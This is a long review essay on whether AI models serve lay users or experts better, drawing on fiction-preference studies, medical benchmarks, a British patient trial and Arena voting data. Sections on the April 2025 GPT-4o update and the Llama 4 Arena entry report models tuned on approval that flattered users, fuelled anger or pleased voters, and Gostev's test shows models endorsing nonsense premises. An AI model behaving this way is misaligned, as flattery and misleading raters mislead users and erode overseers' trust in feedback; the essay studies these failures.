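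The attraction could still be mistaken. Gemini's imitation of Roxane Gay calls its narrator "a kaleidoscope of conflicting emotions" and repeats the idea in several other metaphors. A reader might enjoy such a phrase once and tire of it by the tenth page. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that general readers tolerated this sort of writing far better than writers did. The researchers scored each passage with Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-generated. Pangram's scores rose with the density of clichés, and two of the researchers had checked the clichés by hand. In the comparisons without fine-tuning, their statistical model predicts that writers would choose a passage with a low Pangram score 69% of the time and one with a high score 31% of the time. General readers would choose them 44% and 56% of the time.

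Trained writers can also be drawn to easy prose. In interviews after the study, 21 of them learned which of their preferred passages were AI-generated. One admitted to looking mainly for readability and worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

Some lay judges, however, noticed the same things the writers did but disliked them. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. A reader can reasonably dislike such sentences even if they match Wallace's style, and no medical outcome or failed test could show that reader to be wrong.

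The writers' standard is also open to question. They were mostly aged 25 to 35 and came from a few American programmes. Some said in the interviews that such programmes push students towards a particular style, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared education. They may also have marked passages down because they recognised them as AI. One writer said that "you want to always be picking the person." Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the passages written from the brief but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models, and clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between its scores and the writers' choices. The rest could come from other faults or from dislike of a familiar AI style.

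A better test would show general readers the writers' reasons and ask them to choose again. If many changed their minds, they had probably missed something they cared about. If they agreed that a passage was full of clichés and still preferred it, their taste differs from the writers'. A developer would then have to decide whom the model is for, because replacing general readers with writers as raters could make its prose worse for most of its users. The conflict may be limited, though, since both groups preferred the fine-tuned passages to the human ones.

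### Newer tests and longer texts

All the models in these experiments date from 2024. Tests published in 2026 have mostly asked general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz from March in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI. The newspaper had Claude choose strong human writing and then write its own versions. A blogger who took the quiz objects in *AI or Humans?* (2026) that some of the human samples were not especially good, and that readers of modern American poetry would probably recognise one. A 54% preference is small enough for the choice of samples to matter a good deal.

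In a Villanova University study published in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*, readers rated whole stories by AI higher than human ones. According to *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, 1,682 readers took part, and the study used three human stories and an AI version of each. *Не такі вже й помиї* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, attributes the higher ratings to the AI stories' simplicity and clear structure, which resembles the reasons lay judges gave for their choices. The advantage held only until readers learned who had written each story, according to Mehrotra's *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (2026). Readers therefore care about authorship as well as the text, which blind tests don't measure. With only three pairs of stories, the result may also depend on which stories the researchers chose.

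*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that people also generate a lot of fiction with language models outside experiments. This suggests that AI fiction appeals to them, but it does not show that they would prefer it to a published book.

Readers may be more likely to prefer human writing when they read longer passages. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 avid readers compared human and AI translations of excerpts of about 8,000 words (30 pages) from Japanese, Polish and French books. The AI translations were readable and hard to detect, but their quality varied more within a book, and the readers preferred the human versions. This gives some support to the idea that short passages hide faults that would bother readers in longer ones. But the study is small, and a translator starts from a finished story, whereas an AI novelist would also have to keep the plot and characters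 consistent for hundreds of pages.

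## Medical questions from patients and from clinicians

It is easier in medicine than in literature to tell whether people are well served or only satisfied. Physicians can list what a safe answer to a patient's or a colleague's question must contain, and researchers can check whether people make better decisions after consulting a model.

### Two audiences judged by physicians

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of the two kinds of request. For this study, 141 physicians in China built 2,500 medical cases. The user is a layperson, such as a patient or relative, in 1,004 cases and a professional, such as a doctor, nurse or medical trainee, in the other 1,496. Physicians wrote 30 yes-or-no criteria for each case. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the cases, and GPT-5.1 marked the answers one criterion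 at a time.

The simplest score would be the share of the 30 criteria that an answer meets. Zheng and colleagues were concerned that an answer could collect points here and there while missing the essential advice, so they give no credit for the first nine criteria. An answer that meets s criteria gets a threshold score of

100 × max(0, s − 9) / 21.

| Criteria met | Simple score | Threshold score |
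|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| 15 | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

The threshold comes from physicians' performance. Physicians from leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians marked the answers, which met 10.19 criteria on average. The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero. A zero therefore does not prove an answer is bad. Physicians may leave out things they consider obvious, or the criteria may include more than a good answer needs.

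Averaged over the eleven models, the threshold score was 24.2% for lay cases and 24.1% for professional ones, a difference of 0.02 points before rounding. Eight models scored 0.4 to 2.8 points higher on the professional cases. The other three scored higher on the lay cases, GPT-5.2 by 1.7 points, Grok 4.1 Fast by 3.6 and Baichuan M3 by 5.3. If scores for individual cases have a standard deviation of about 20 points, a difference of up to 1.6 points for any one model could easily be due to chance, and six of the eleven differences are smaller than that.

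The equal scores are evidence against the claim that AI systems serve laypeople better, at least when physicians set the standard. But the standard differs between the two audiences. The physicians drew on a shared list of 73 general criteria, some of which require plain language for lay users but standard terminology and detailed reasoning for professionals. Equal scores therefore mean that the models fall about equally short of what physicians want for each audience.

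Zheng and colleagues' case selection could also have hidden a difference. They had physicians mark answers from three older models, then removed the cases on which the models scored above 50%. Suppose half of the original lay cases and a fifth of the professional ones were easy, and models met 70% of the criteria on easy cases and 40% on hard ones. The averages would have been 55% for lay cases and 46% for professional ones. Removing all the easy cases would leave both at 40%, hiding a real advantage for laypeople. Without the number of cases removed from each group, we can't tell whether this happened.

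The equal averages could also hide better performance for professionals. Patient education is more than twice as common among the low-difficulty cases as in the whole collection, which suggests that lay cases may be easier on average. The models scored 28.5% on low-difficulty cases and 18.0% on high-difficulty ones. If lay cases are easier, equal averages would mean that the models do better for professionals on cases of equal difficulty. Zheng and colleagues sorted the cases by searching for keywords in the user's stated role, and any sorting mistakes would also make the two groups look more alike.

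The subject of the request mattered far more than the audience. The models averaged 36.5% on extracting information from clinical documents, but 18.3% on finding evidence and following guidelines, 17.8% on drug interactions and contraindications, and 15.5% on interpreting imaging and pathology. The physician's request about the tired woman on warfarin involves two of these weak areas, because it asks for treatments that do not interact with the drug and a guideline to support each one. A patient's short, informal question about whether a herbal remedy is safe with warfarin also involves a weak area, drug interactions.

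### Omissions that patients cannot see

Some criteria recur across many cases and concern clear communication, disclaimers and general safety. The models met these 60.2% of the time, but they met the criteria about the clinical content of a particular case only 38.8% of the time. The gap was at least 15 points for every model. In one case, a patient probably had lung inflammation caused by cancer immunotherapy, and all eleven models left out the same specialist tests and the same steps for managing the reaction.

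A patient can see whether an answer is clear and polite and recommends seeing a doctor, but is unlikely to know that a test is missing. One would expect this pattern if training had rewarded the features that lay raters notice, but also if general criteria were easier to meet. The same disclaimer can serve in hundreds of cases, while each clinical criterion needs specific knowledge. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

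*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why patients find omissions particularly hard to detect. A false statement may contradict something the patient reads elsewhere, but an answer that describes a drug's benefits and leaves out a dangerous interaction gives no hint that anything is missing. In one of the paper's two collections, clinicians judged that 34% of the answers, mostly from older models, omitted something that could cause more than mild harm.

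The researchers tested whether automated graders could find incomplete answers. They gave three models increasingly detailed marking instructions and measured how often a grader scored a complete answer above an incomplete one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, excluding one test in which the answer key favored the graders. Even with the graders' scores, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

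Even when a grader and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one answer about pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the grader flagged the lack of any mention of pre-eclampsia or advice on when to seek help. Training a model on this grader's verdicts might produce longer lists of warnings that still omit the one the clinician considered important. But the strongest grader in the study was GPT-5 Mini, and larger models may do better. The second collection also relied on another model, GPT-4.1, to decide which answers met enough of the physicians' criteria.

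As in other professional fields, automated graders are much more reliable once specialists have written the criteria. Zheng and colleagues had two separate groups of physicians, 135 in all, mark the same 2,750 answers. On a score that weights met and unmet criteria equally, where 1 is perfect agreement, the two groups' agreement averaged 0.77 across the models, and GPT-5.1's agreement with them averaged 0.76. However, GPT-5.1 was much stricter, marking 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

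Zheng and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on more than 52,000 of the physicians' decisions. Its average agreement with the two groups rose from 0.78 to 0.83, higher than the physicians' agreement with each other. A small model can therefore learn to apply physicians' criteria much as physicians do. The test used answers from models that the grader had not seen in training, but it seems to have used the same 250 cases and criteria, so the grader might do worse on new cases or criteria.

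### Requests written by clinicians

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 conversations, some with laypeople and others with health professionals. According to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria that apply to it, divided by the total of the positive points. A negative score counts as zero.

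In one example, a doctor writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and has dropping blood pressure, and that the doctor is "not really sure what to do". The answer earns 7 points for recommending fluids but misses 8 for not stating a dose of clotting factor. It also doesn't tell the doctor to call for help immediately, so it misses 10 more points and receives a 10-point penalty. The total is −3 out of a possible 25, which is scored as zero. The request comes from an expert but is still vague, because it doesn't state the most important requirement, an immediate call for help.

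The public HealthBench data show which users are health professionals, so researchers could compare scores for the two audiences. But the conversations and criteria would still differ between them, as they do in the Chinese cases. HealthBench has also become less useful for comparing current models. *InclusionMed* (2026), which tests medical benchmarks and ranks models on them, dropped it because eight quite different models scored too similarly.

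In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which consists of 525 requests from clinicians about consultations, documentation and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the scores at launch included:

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
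| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot that can search and cite medical literature, scored 15 points higher than the physicians. This is strong evidence that a model can answer demanding expert requests well, even if part of the lead comes from stating things that physicians leave unsaid.

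Newer models have improved further. *InclusionMed* tested them in November 2026 and reported the results for the ten highest-ranked models by the kind of expertise each request needs:

| Expertise needed | Median of ten models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 82.0 |
| Medical understanding | 60.5 | 63.7 |
| Evidence-based medicine | 58.7 | 62.4 |
| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 | 63.6 |
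| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 62.5 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 | 56.3 |

Every request belongs to one of these six categories, so GPT-6 Astra's overall score must be at least 56.3, well above the physicians' 43.7, even without the special clinical version.

All ten models scored highest on patient communication, which suggests that they are better at explaining medicine than at deciding on treatment. But the requests in this category came from clinicians, so the result does not show how well the models answer patients, and none of the project's five benchmarks mainly tests that. The category is also small, with only 32 of the 1,034 tasks across the five benchmarks, so HealthBench Professional can contain at most 32 such tasks.

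HealthBench Professional can't measure a gap between lay and expert requests because it contains no lay requests. The physicians' score doesn't help, since it only shows how well physicians answer the same requests.

The scores also don't measure how often an ordinary clinician gets a good answer, because OpenAI chose difficult requests. In about a third of the examples, doctors were trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. A model that scores 30 on the hardest tenth of ordinary requests and 80 on the rest would average 75. If the hardest requests became 3.5 times as common relative to the others, they would make up 28% of the total, and the same model would average 66.

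Before the release of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. The same product scored 59.0 on the benchmark. The everyday requests were easier, and a doctor can consider an answer safe and accurate even if it omits several items that a rubric would reward. These doctors could judge the answers and were nearly always satisfied, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that specialists are usually disappointed. Without similar ratings from patients, however, it is impossible to tell which group was more satisfied.

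### Where the model's knowledge gets lost

An AI model that scores well on medical questions may not help patients who use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested this with 1,298 members of the British public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones or pneumonia, and agreed on what the patient should do in each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

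Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. For each one, they chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

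The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models. This allowed them to follow the right diagnosis from the model to the participant's final answer:

| Who named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
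| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost because the models didn't name a relevant condition during the conversation. At least another 34 were lost because participants left a relevant condition out of their answers after the model had named it.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used models. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The four groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. Overall, 43% of their choices were correct, compared with 56.3% for the models alone and 20% for guessing. Most participants who chose wrongly underestimated how urgent the situation was, whether or not they had used a model.

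To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed for the diagnosis, and in nine of these the participant never added more symptoms. In one gallstones case, for example, the participant did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The participants had all these details in front of them but apparently didn't know which ones mattered. A doctor would normally ask for the relevant ones.

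In another pair of conversations, two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but the person who got the better advice had given a more precise description. Only that person mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. The model should have recognised the danger in both messages, or at least asked how the headache began.

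The second loss occurs when participants choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random. A better initial description would not solve this problem, because participants would still have to recognise the right answer among several plausible ones.

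The researchers also repeated the experiment with language models in place of the human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. This is a reason for caution about the studies of clarifying questions that used simulated users, since real people may explain themselves less well and use the answers less.

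One limit of the experiment is that the participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it better or take more care. Another is that the data date from August to October 2024, and current models are much stronger. But greater medical knowledge might not help much, because the models in the study already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario. Models would have to get better at asking questions and making the important advice stand out. Asking questions is still a relative weakness. In the November results for HealthBench Professional, criteria about gathering and clarifying information had the lowest median pass rate of eight types, at 66.1%.

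The experiment also had no group of physicians using the same models, so it can't show that laypeople get less of a model's knowledge than experts do. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians who used a model did only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians who didn't, and worse than the model alone. Medical training doesn't seem to guarantee that people will use a model's advice well.

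### Changes in wording that should not matter

Patients and clinicians also word their questions differently. A reliable adviser should give the same advice for the same medical facts, whether the question is written formally or casually. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tests this by changing the patient's gender, the style of the language or the format of a case while keeping the clinical content the same. It reports that changes in gender and style affected the models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'. Compared with clinicians, the models also ordered more resources, such as laboratory tests, and recommended self-care at home less often.

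Some changes of format also affected the clinicians, who recommended fewer resources when they read a summary or a conversation instead of the original case. These formats can hide clinical details or make them less prominent, so the clinicians may have been responding reasonably to having less information. A patient's informal account could have the same effect if it leaves out details that a medical record would contain.

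Phrasing a question positively or negatively can also influence the answer. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) tested eight models on 6,614 pairs of patients' questions about treatments. For both questions in a pair, the models received the same documents, chosen by experts. They were significantly more likely to reach contradictory conclusions when one question was positive and the other negative than when both were positive or both negative. A patient who hopes that a treatment works may therefore get more encouragement than one who doubts it, even though the evidence is the same. The hopeful patient will probably be pleased with the answer, and has no reason to rephrase the question negatively.

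These two studies suggest that wording can disadvantage some patients, but not that it disadvantages laypeople in general. Clinicians can also ask leading questions. Neither study compares the quality of answers to lay and expert requests.

More detailed instructions did not consistently lead to better clinical decisions either, according to *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026). The study gave thirty models clinical evidence about cancer patients with a broad question, a focused question or a detailed checklist of what to cover. The evidence and the criteria for judging the answers stayed the same, so the study comes close to isolating the effect of the request.

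This is consistent with the headache example, where the one extra detail that made the difference was a fact about the patient. The checklist instead told the models how to answer. In the cancer study, the models already had the facts whichever question they received. A clinician's request may get better advice mainly because it includes the test results and current drugs, and a patient who supplied the same facts in plain language could benefit just as much. Asking for five causes in ranked order, however, gives the model no new information about what is wrong.

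### Better advice or only greater satisfaction

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) asked people to rate medical answers from doctors and from AI without telling them which were which. They rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to act on them. The AI answers came from models that are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but there is little reason to think that readers have become much better at noticing medical errors.

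Bean and colleagues' experiment measured both satisfaction and results. Afterwards, participants rated how likely they were to recommend language models to friends and family. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend them for medical purposes, even though they did not choose better courses of action and named fewer relevant conditions.

The finding did not extend to Llama 3 or Command R+, whose users were about as likely as the control group to recommend language models, so using a fluent chatbot does not automatically create false confidence. Participants were also more confident on average when they chose the correct action than when they chose a wrong one, so they had some idea of how well they had done. The ratings concern language models in general, which the control group had mostly not used in the experiment, so they do not directly measure satisfaction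 with a particular answer.

Some benefits would not show up in these results. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients kept diaries and gave interviews about using language models while seeking care. They reported that the models helped them describe their symptoms, decide what to raise with the doctor and ask for clarification during short appointments. If they are right, a model could help a patient even when its diagnosis is wrong, by turning a vague complaint into a more precise one for someone who can check it. But these are patients' own accounts, and they might overrate this help just as others overrate medical answers.

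On the present evidence, laypeople do not get better medical answers than professionals. Answers scored against physicians' criteria were no better for lay cases, and people who used models in the Oxford experiment did no better than those who searched the web. The evidence better supports the idea that laypeople are satisfied with answers whose faults they cannot see. The doctors who tested ChatGPT for Clinicians were also satisfied, but they had much better reason to be, since they could judge the answers and the product had outscored physicians on difficult requests. In medicine, AI may now serve clinicians best, because they know which facts to supply and can recognise a good answer.

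## Public votes and user feedback as a measure of quality

Ordinary users judge AI answers in far greater numbers than physicians or writers do. They vote on public comparison sites or click thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots. Unlike most paid raters, these users know what they wanted from the answer. They are less reliable judges of factual accuracy, since people often ask about subjects they don't know.

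### How Arena rates models

Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena, which was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one or marks both as bad. The site names the models only after the vote. It fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes and reports the ratings on the Elo scale. By November 22, 2026, the site had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

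In November 2025, the site began to publish separate ratings for expert prompts. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model (DeepSeek-V3) classifies each prompt by whether its reasoning and framing are typical of an expert. It labels about 5.5% of prompts as expert. An Arena help page attributes these prompts to "expert contributors", but the method does not check who wrote them.

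LMArena accepts that its expert labels are noisier than those of hired experts would be. One prompt with the label asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in game theory, but an economics student could have written it. A request for an in-depth account, with sources, of how to enforce an adjudication order in India did not get the label, though it could easily have come from a lawyer. The Kakutani prompt is also technical without being precise, because it does not specify the answer's length, level or form.

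LMArena's expert ranking seems to capture something about professional work. LMArena compared it with results from GDPval, a benchmark of professional assignments. Among the models they had in common, both placed Grok 4 second to last and GPT-4o last, but they ordered Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat differently.

### General and expert ratings compared

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the two kinds of rating for 139 models, using data from December 1, 2025 and a statistical adjustment for the style of the answers. Two of the models were almost level on general prompts and far apart on expert ones:

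| Model | General rating | Expert rating | Expert advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 | −25 |

These ratings imply that Grok would win about 51% of votes against Opus on general prompts, and Opus would win about 65% on expert prompts. LMArena picked this pair to show a strong contrast, and most differences were smaller. The median advantage was +15 for the 42 models that reason before answering and −9 for the other 97. Reasoning models also tend to be newer, which could explain part of this gap, but the averages for individual companies show the same pattern:

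| Company | Reasoning models | Other models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +35 | +16 | +22 |
| xAI | +14 | −23 | +3 |
| Google | +16 | −29 | −15 |

Google's low average comes largely from its open-weight Gemma models. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o lost between 18 and 39 points on expert prompts.

Opus 4.5 had a larger advantage without reasoning (+85) than with it (+52), but this difference could be due to chance because expert ratings rest on far fewer votes than general ones. A few weeks earlier, the highest expert score had a margin of error of ±26 points, according to LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025). The 105-point gap between Opus and Grok is too large to be due to chance.

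Arena has not published a newer analysis of this kind, but its ratings from November 2026 show a similar pattern. Opus 4.5 ranked higher on prompts about software and IT (45th) than on all prompts (54th), while Grok 4.1 ranked lower (87th, compared with 69th). The software and IT prompts include many beginners' questions, so they are only a rough substitute for expert ones.

Some models that differ in age and price also have nearly the same general rating. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,502 in November, while the older and cheaper Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503. Either the newer model is no better at the requests visitors bring, or visitors can't see how it is better.

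### Why a high rating can hide bad answers

Bradley–Terry ratings depend only on differences between models, so they measure how a model did against its competitors. If every model answered expert prompts much worse than general ones, the ratings could stay the same. An expert advantage of +85 therefore does not mean that Opus 4.5 served experts better than it served everyone else.

Suppose that model A answers 90% of general requests well and model B answers 80% well. Voters pick the good answer if only one is good, and otherwise choose at random. Model A then wins 55% of the votes, which gives it a rating lead of 35 points. Suppose also that the two models answer only 20% and 10% of expert requests well. Model A again wins 55% of the votes and leads by 35 points, even though both answers are bad in 72% of the expert comparisons and only 2% of the general ones.

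Votes that mark both answers as bad provide an absolute measure. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk based on Arena's data, Gostev (2026) reports their share in comparisons between the top 25 models. It fell from 17–20% before reasoning models appeared to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, and then to about 9%. On expert software prompts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. The share also fell sharply in mathematics, but less in medicine, finance and law.

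Experts rejected both answers in 13% of comparisons and general voters in 9%, which is the most direct sign in Arena's data that experts are less satisfied. But voters can't reject an answer for faults they don't notice. If both answers were bad in 13% of comparisons for each group, general voters would only have to overlook about three in ten of those cases to reach 9%. The expert prompts were probably harder as well, and Gostev notes that users' requests and expectations have changed over time.

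The person who writes a prompt also votes on the answers, so switching from general to expert prompts changes both the request and the judge. This makes it hard to explain why ratings are more spread out on expert prompts. In samples with equal numbers of votes, the top 30 models spanned an average of 56 points on all prompts and 84 on expert ones. The models' answers to expert prompts may have differed more, or the voters may have been more careful, since careless votes pull ratings together. Researchers could separate these causes by having lay voters judge the answers to expert prompts, using the 5,000 expert conversations that LMArena has released.

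Votes also tend to miss mistakes that the asker shares. Gostev separately tested whether models catch such mistakes, using about 155 questions that sound technical but make no sense. One question was how much of the variation in a team's software release frequency comes from its indentation style and how much from the length of its variable names. Claude Sonnet replied that no one could meaningfully measure this. Gemini objected at first, then gave reasons to treat both as good indicators of a team's engineering culture. People who ask such a question in earnest might well prefer Gemini's answer. Gostev reports that the GPT and Gemini models he tested went along with the nonsense about half the time.

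### A Llama model tuned for votes

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the Arena ratings and released a different version to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison also quotes an interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it was "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top". The public version, which had no such tuning, ranked 260th in November 2026, although many of the models above it are newer.

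A company could also test many versions of a model privately before release and publish the one with the luckiest score. Arena estimates that this would add only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect would disappear as new votes came in. It argues that any larger gain must come from substantial improvements to the model. This answers the concern about luck well, but a model tuned to please voters would also keep winning new votes. A lasting gain therefore shows that the model has improved only if voters prefer better answers.

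LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons involving Llama 4. If the usual 5.5% used expert prompts, that is only about 110 comparisons, too few to show reliably whether the tuning pleased experts less than other voters. LMArena's rules now restrict the ratings to models generally available to the public, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

### The GPT-4o update

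Laboratory experiments have shown that training on ratings can produce models that mislead their raters. A related failure occurred in a widely used product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which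 had kept sycophancy in check.

Testing changes one at a time can miss such a problem. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the scores by 0.4 points towards the flattering one. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 points after any one change, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and further training makes it more common.

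OpenAI's checks before the release gave conflicting results. Its automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who were experienced designers of model behaviour rather than specialists in fields such as medicine or law, thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

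In this case, a model did better on a measure of user satisfaction, but OpenAI soon judged it harmful to users. That supports the view that rewarding approval can make answers worse. Unlike a wrong dose of warfarin, however, the flattery was visible to users, and some presumably enjoyed it. OpenAI also does not report separate results for specialists, so it is unclear from this case whether the update harmed specialists or lay users more.

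User feedback also had some value. It was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend after the release, when it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. A larger and more varied group of users, with more time, may have noticed what the small test missed.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a model over problems such as deception or false statements even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people eventually discover that an answer was bad. For example, a user who followed advice to rest and is still tired a month later might change a thumbs-up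 to a thumbs-down. Long-term feedback would help less with faults that users never discover.

### Everyday conversations sorted by expertise

People visit Arena to compare models, so their requests may differ from the ones they make at work or at home. Microsoft and Anthropic have studied ordinary conversations with their own chatbots, using language models to estimate the level of each conversation and how well it went.

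*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) examined 25,033 English conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. For each conversation, GPT-4 rated the user's expertise from their messages and the chatbot's from its replies, both on a five-level scale from novice to expert. An automated rubric estimated the user's satisfaction on a scale from −100 to 100.

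GPT-4 rated 63.9% of the users as novices and only 6.8% as proficient or expert, while it rated the chatbot as proficient or expert in 77% of conversations. Users at every level tended to be more satisfied when the chatbot replied at a high level. Satisfaction fell when the user's level was above the chatbot's, and the average became negative once the gap reached one level. The correlation between this gap and satisfaction was −0.29 on complex tasks and close to zero (−0.04) on simple ones.

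These results suggest that experts are disappointed mainly by answers below their level, which were uncommon. The results are also evidence against the idea that laypeople want simple answers, although novices wrote more when the chatbot replied at a level closer to their own.

However, the labels cannot separate lay requests from vague ones. GPT-4's instructions described a novice as someone who may ask vague or general questions, so it could label a physician who wrote a hasty question as a novice. Three of the researchers checked the labels on 150 conversations and agreed with GPT-4 at least 70% of the time, but they used only three levels because they found it very hard to tell five apart.

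The satisfaction scores also depend on whether users notice errors. A user who doesn't realize a dose is wrong may thank the chatbot and look satisfied, while an expert who corrects it is clearly dissatisfied. A reply's poor quality might also cause both a low expertise label and the user's annoyance, whatever the user's own expertise. Palta and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and suggest experiments that deliberately vary the chatbot's level of expertise.

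Anthropic's Economic Index uses similar methods to study how people use Claude. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) summarises the January report, which covers about a million chatbot conversations and a million transcripts, mostly of business use, from Anthropic's programming interface. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person without AI and how many years of education someone would need to understand the request, and judged whether it had completed the task.

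The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that success rates fell as work became more complex. Learn Anthropic's *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) reports a 66% success rate for requests that require a college education, but also an estimated 12-fold speedup on such tasks with Claude, compared with 9-fold for tasks at high-school level. People with demanding requests may therefore fail more often but still save more time.

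The lower success rate on complex work fits the explanation that complex requests have more requirements to miss. But the education level describes the request, not the person. A physician who asks for a packing list counts as making a simple request, and a patient who pastes in a pathology report may count as making an advanced one. Claude also judged its own answers, and may have missed the same errors when judging an answer as when writing it.

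Even an impartial judge cannot tell from a transcript whether a program later crashed or a client rejected a report. In June, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside users' sessions, and it has added a user survey.

Users' experience with the chatbot may matter as well as their knowledge of the subject. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic Economic Index shows Claude usage diversifying across lower-wage tasks* summarises Anthropic's March report, in which people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate than newer users. The difference remained after Anthropic accounted for task type and country. The longer-term users may have learned to write better requests, or early adopters may have been more skilled from the start.

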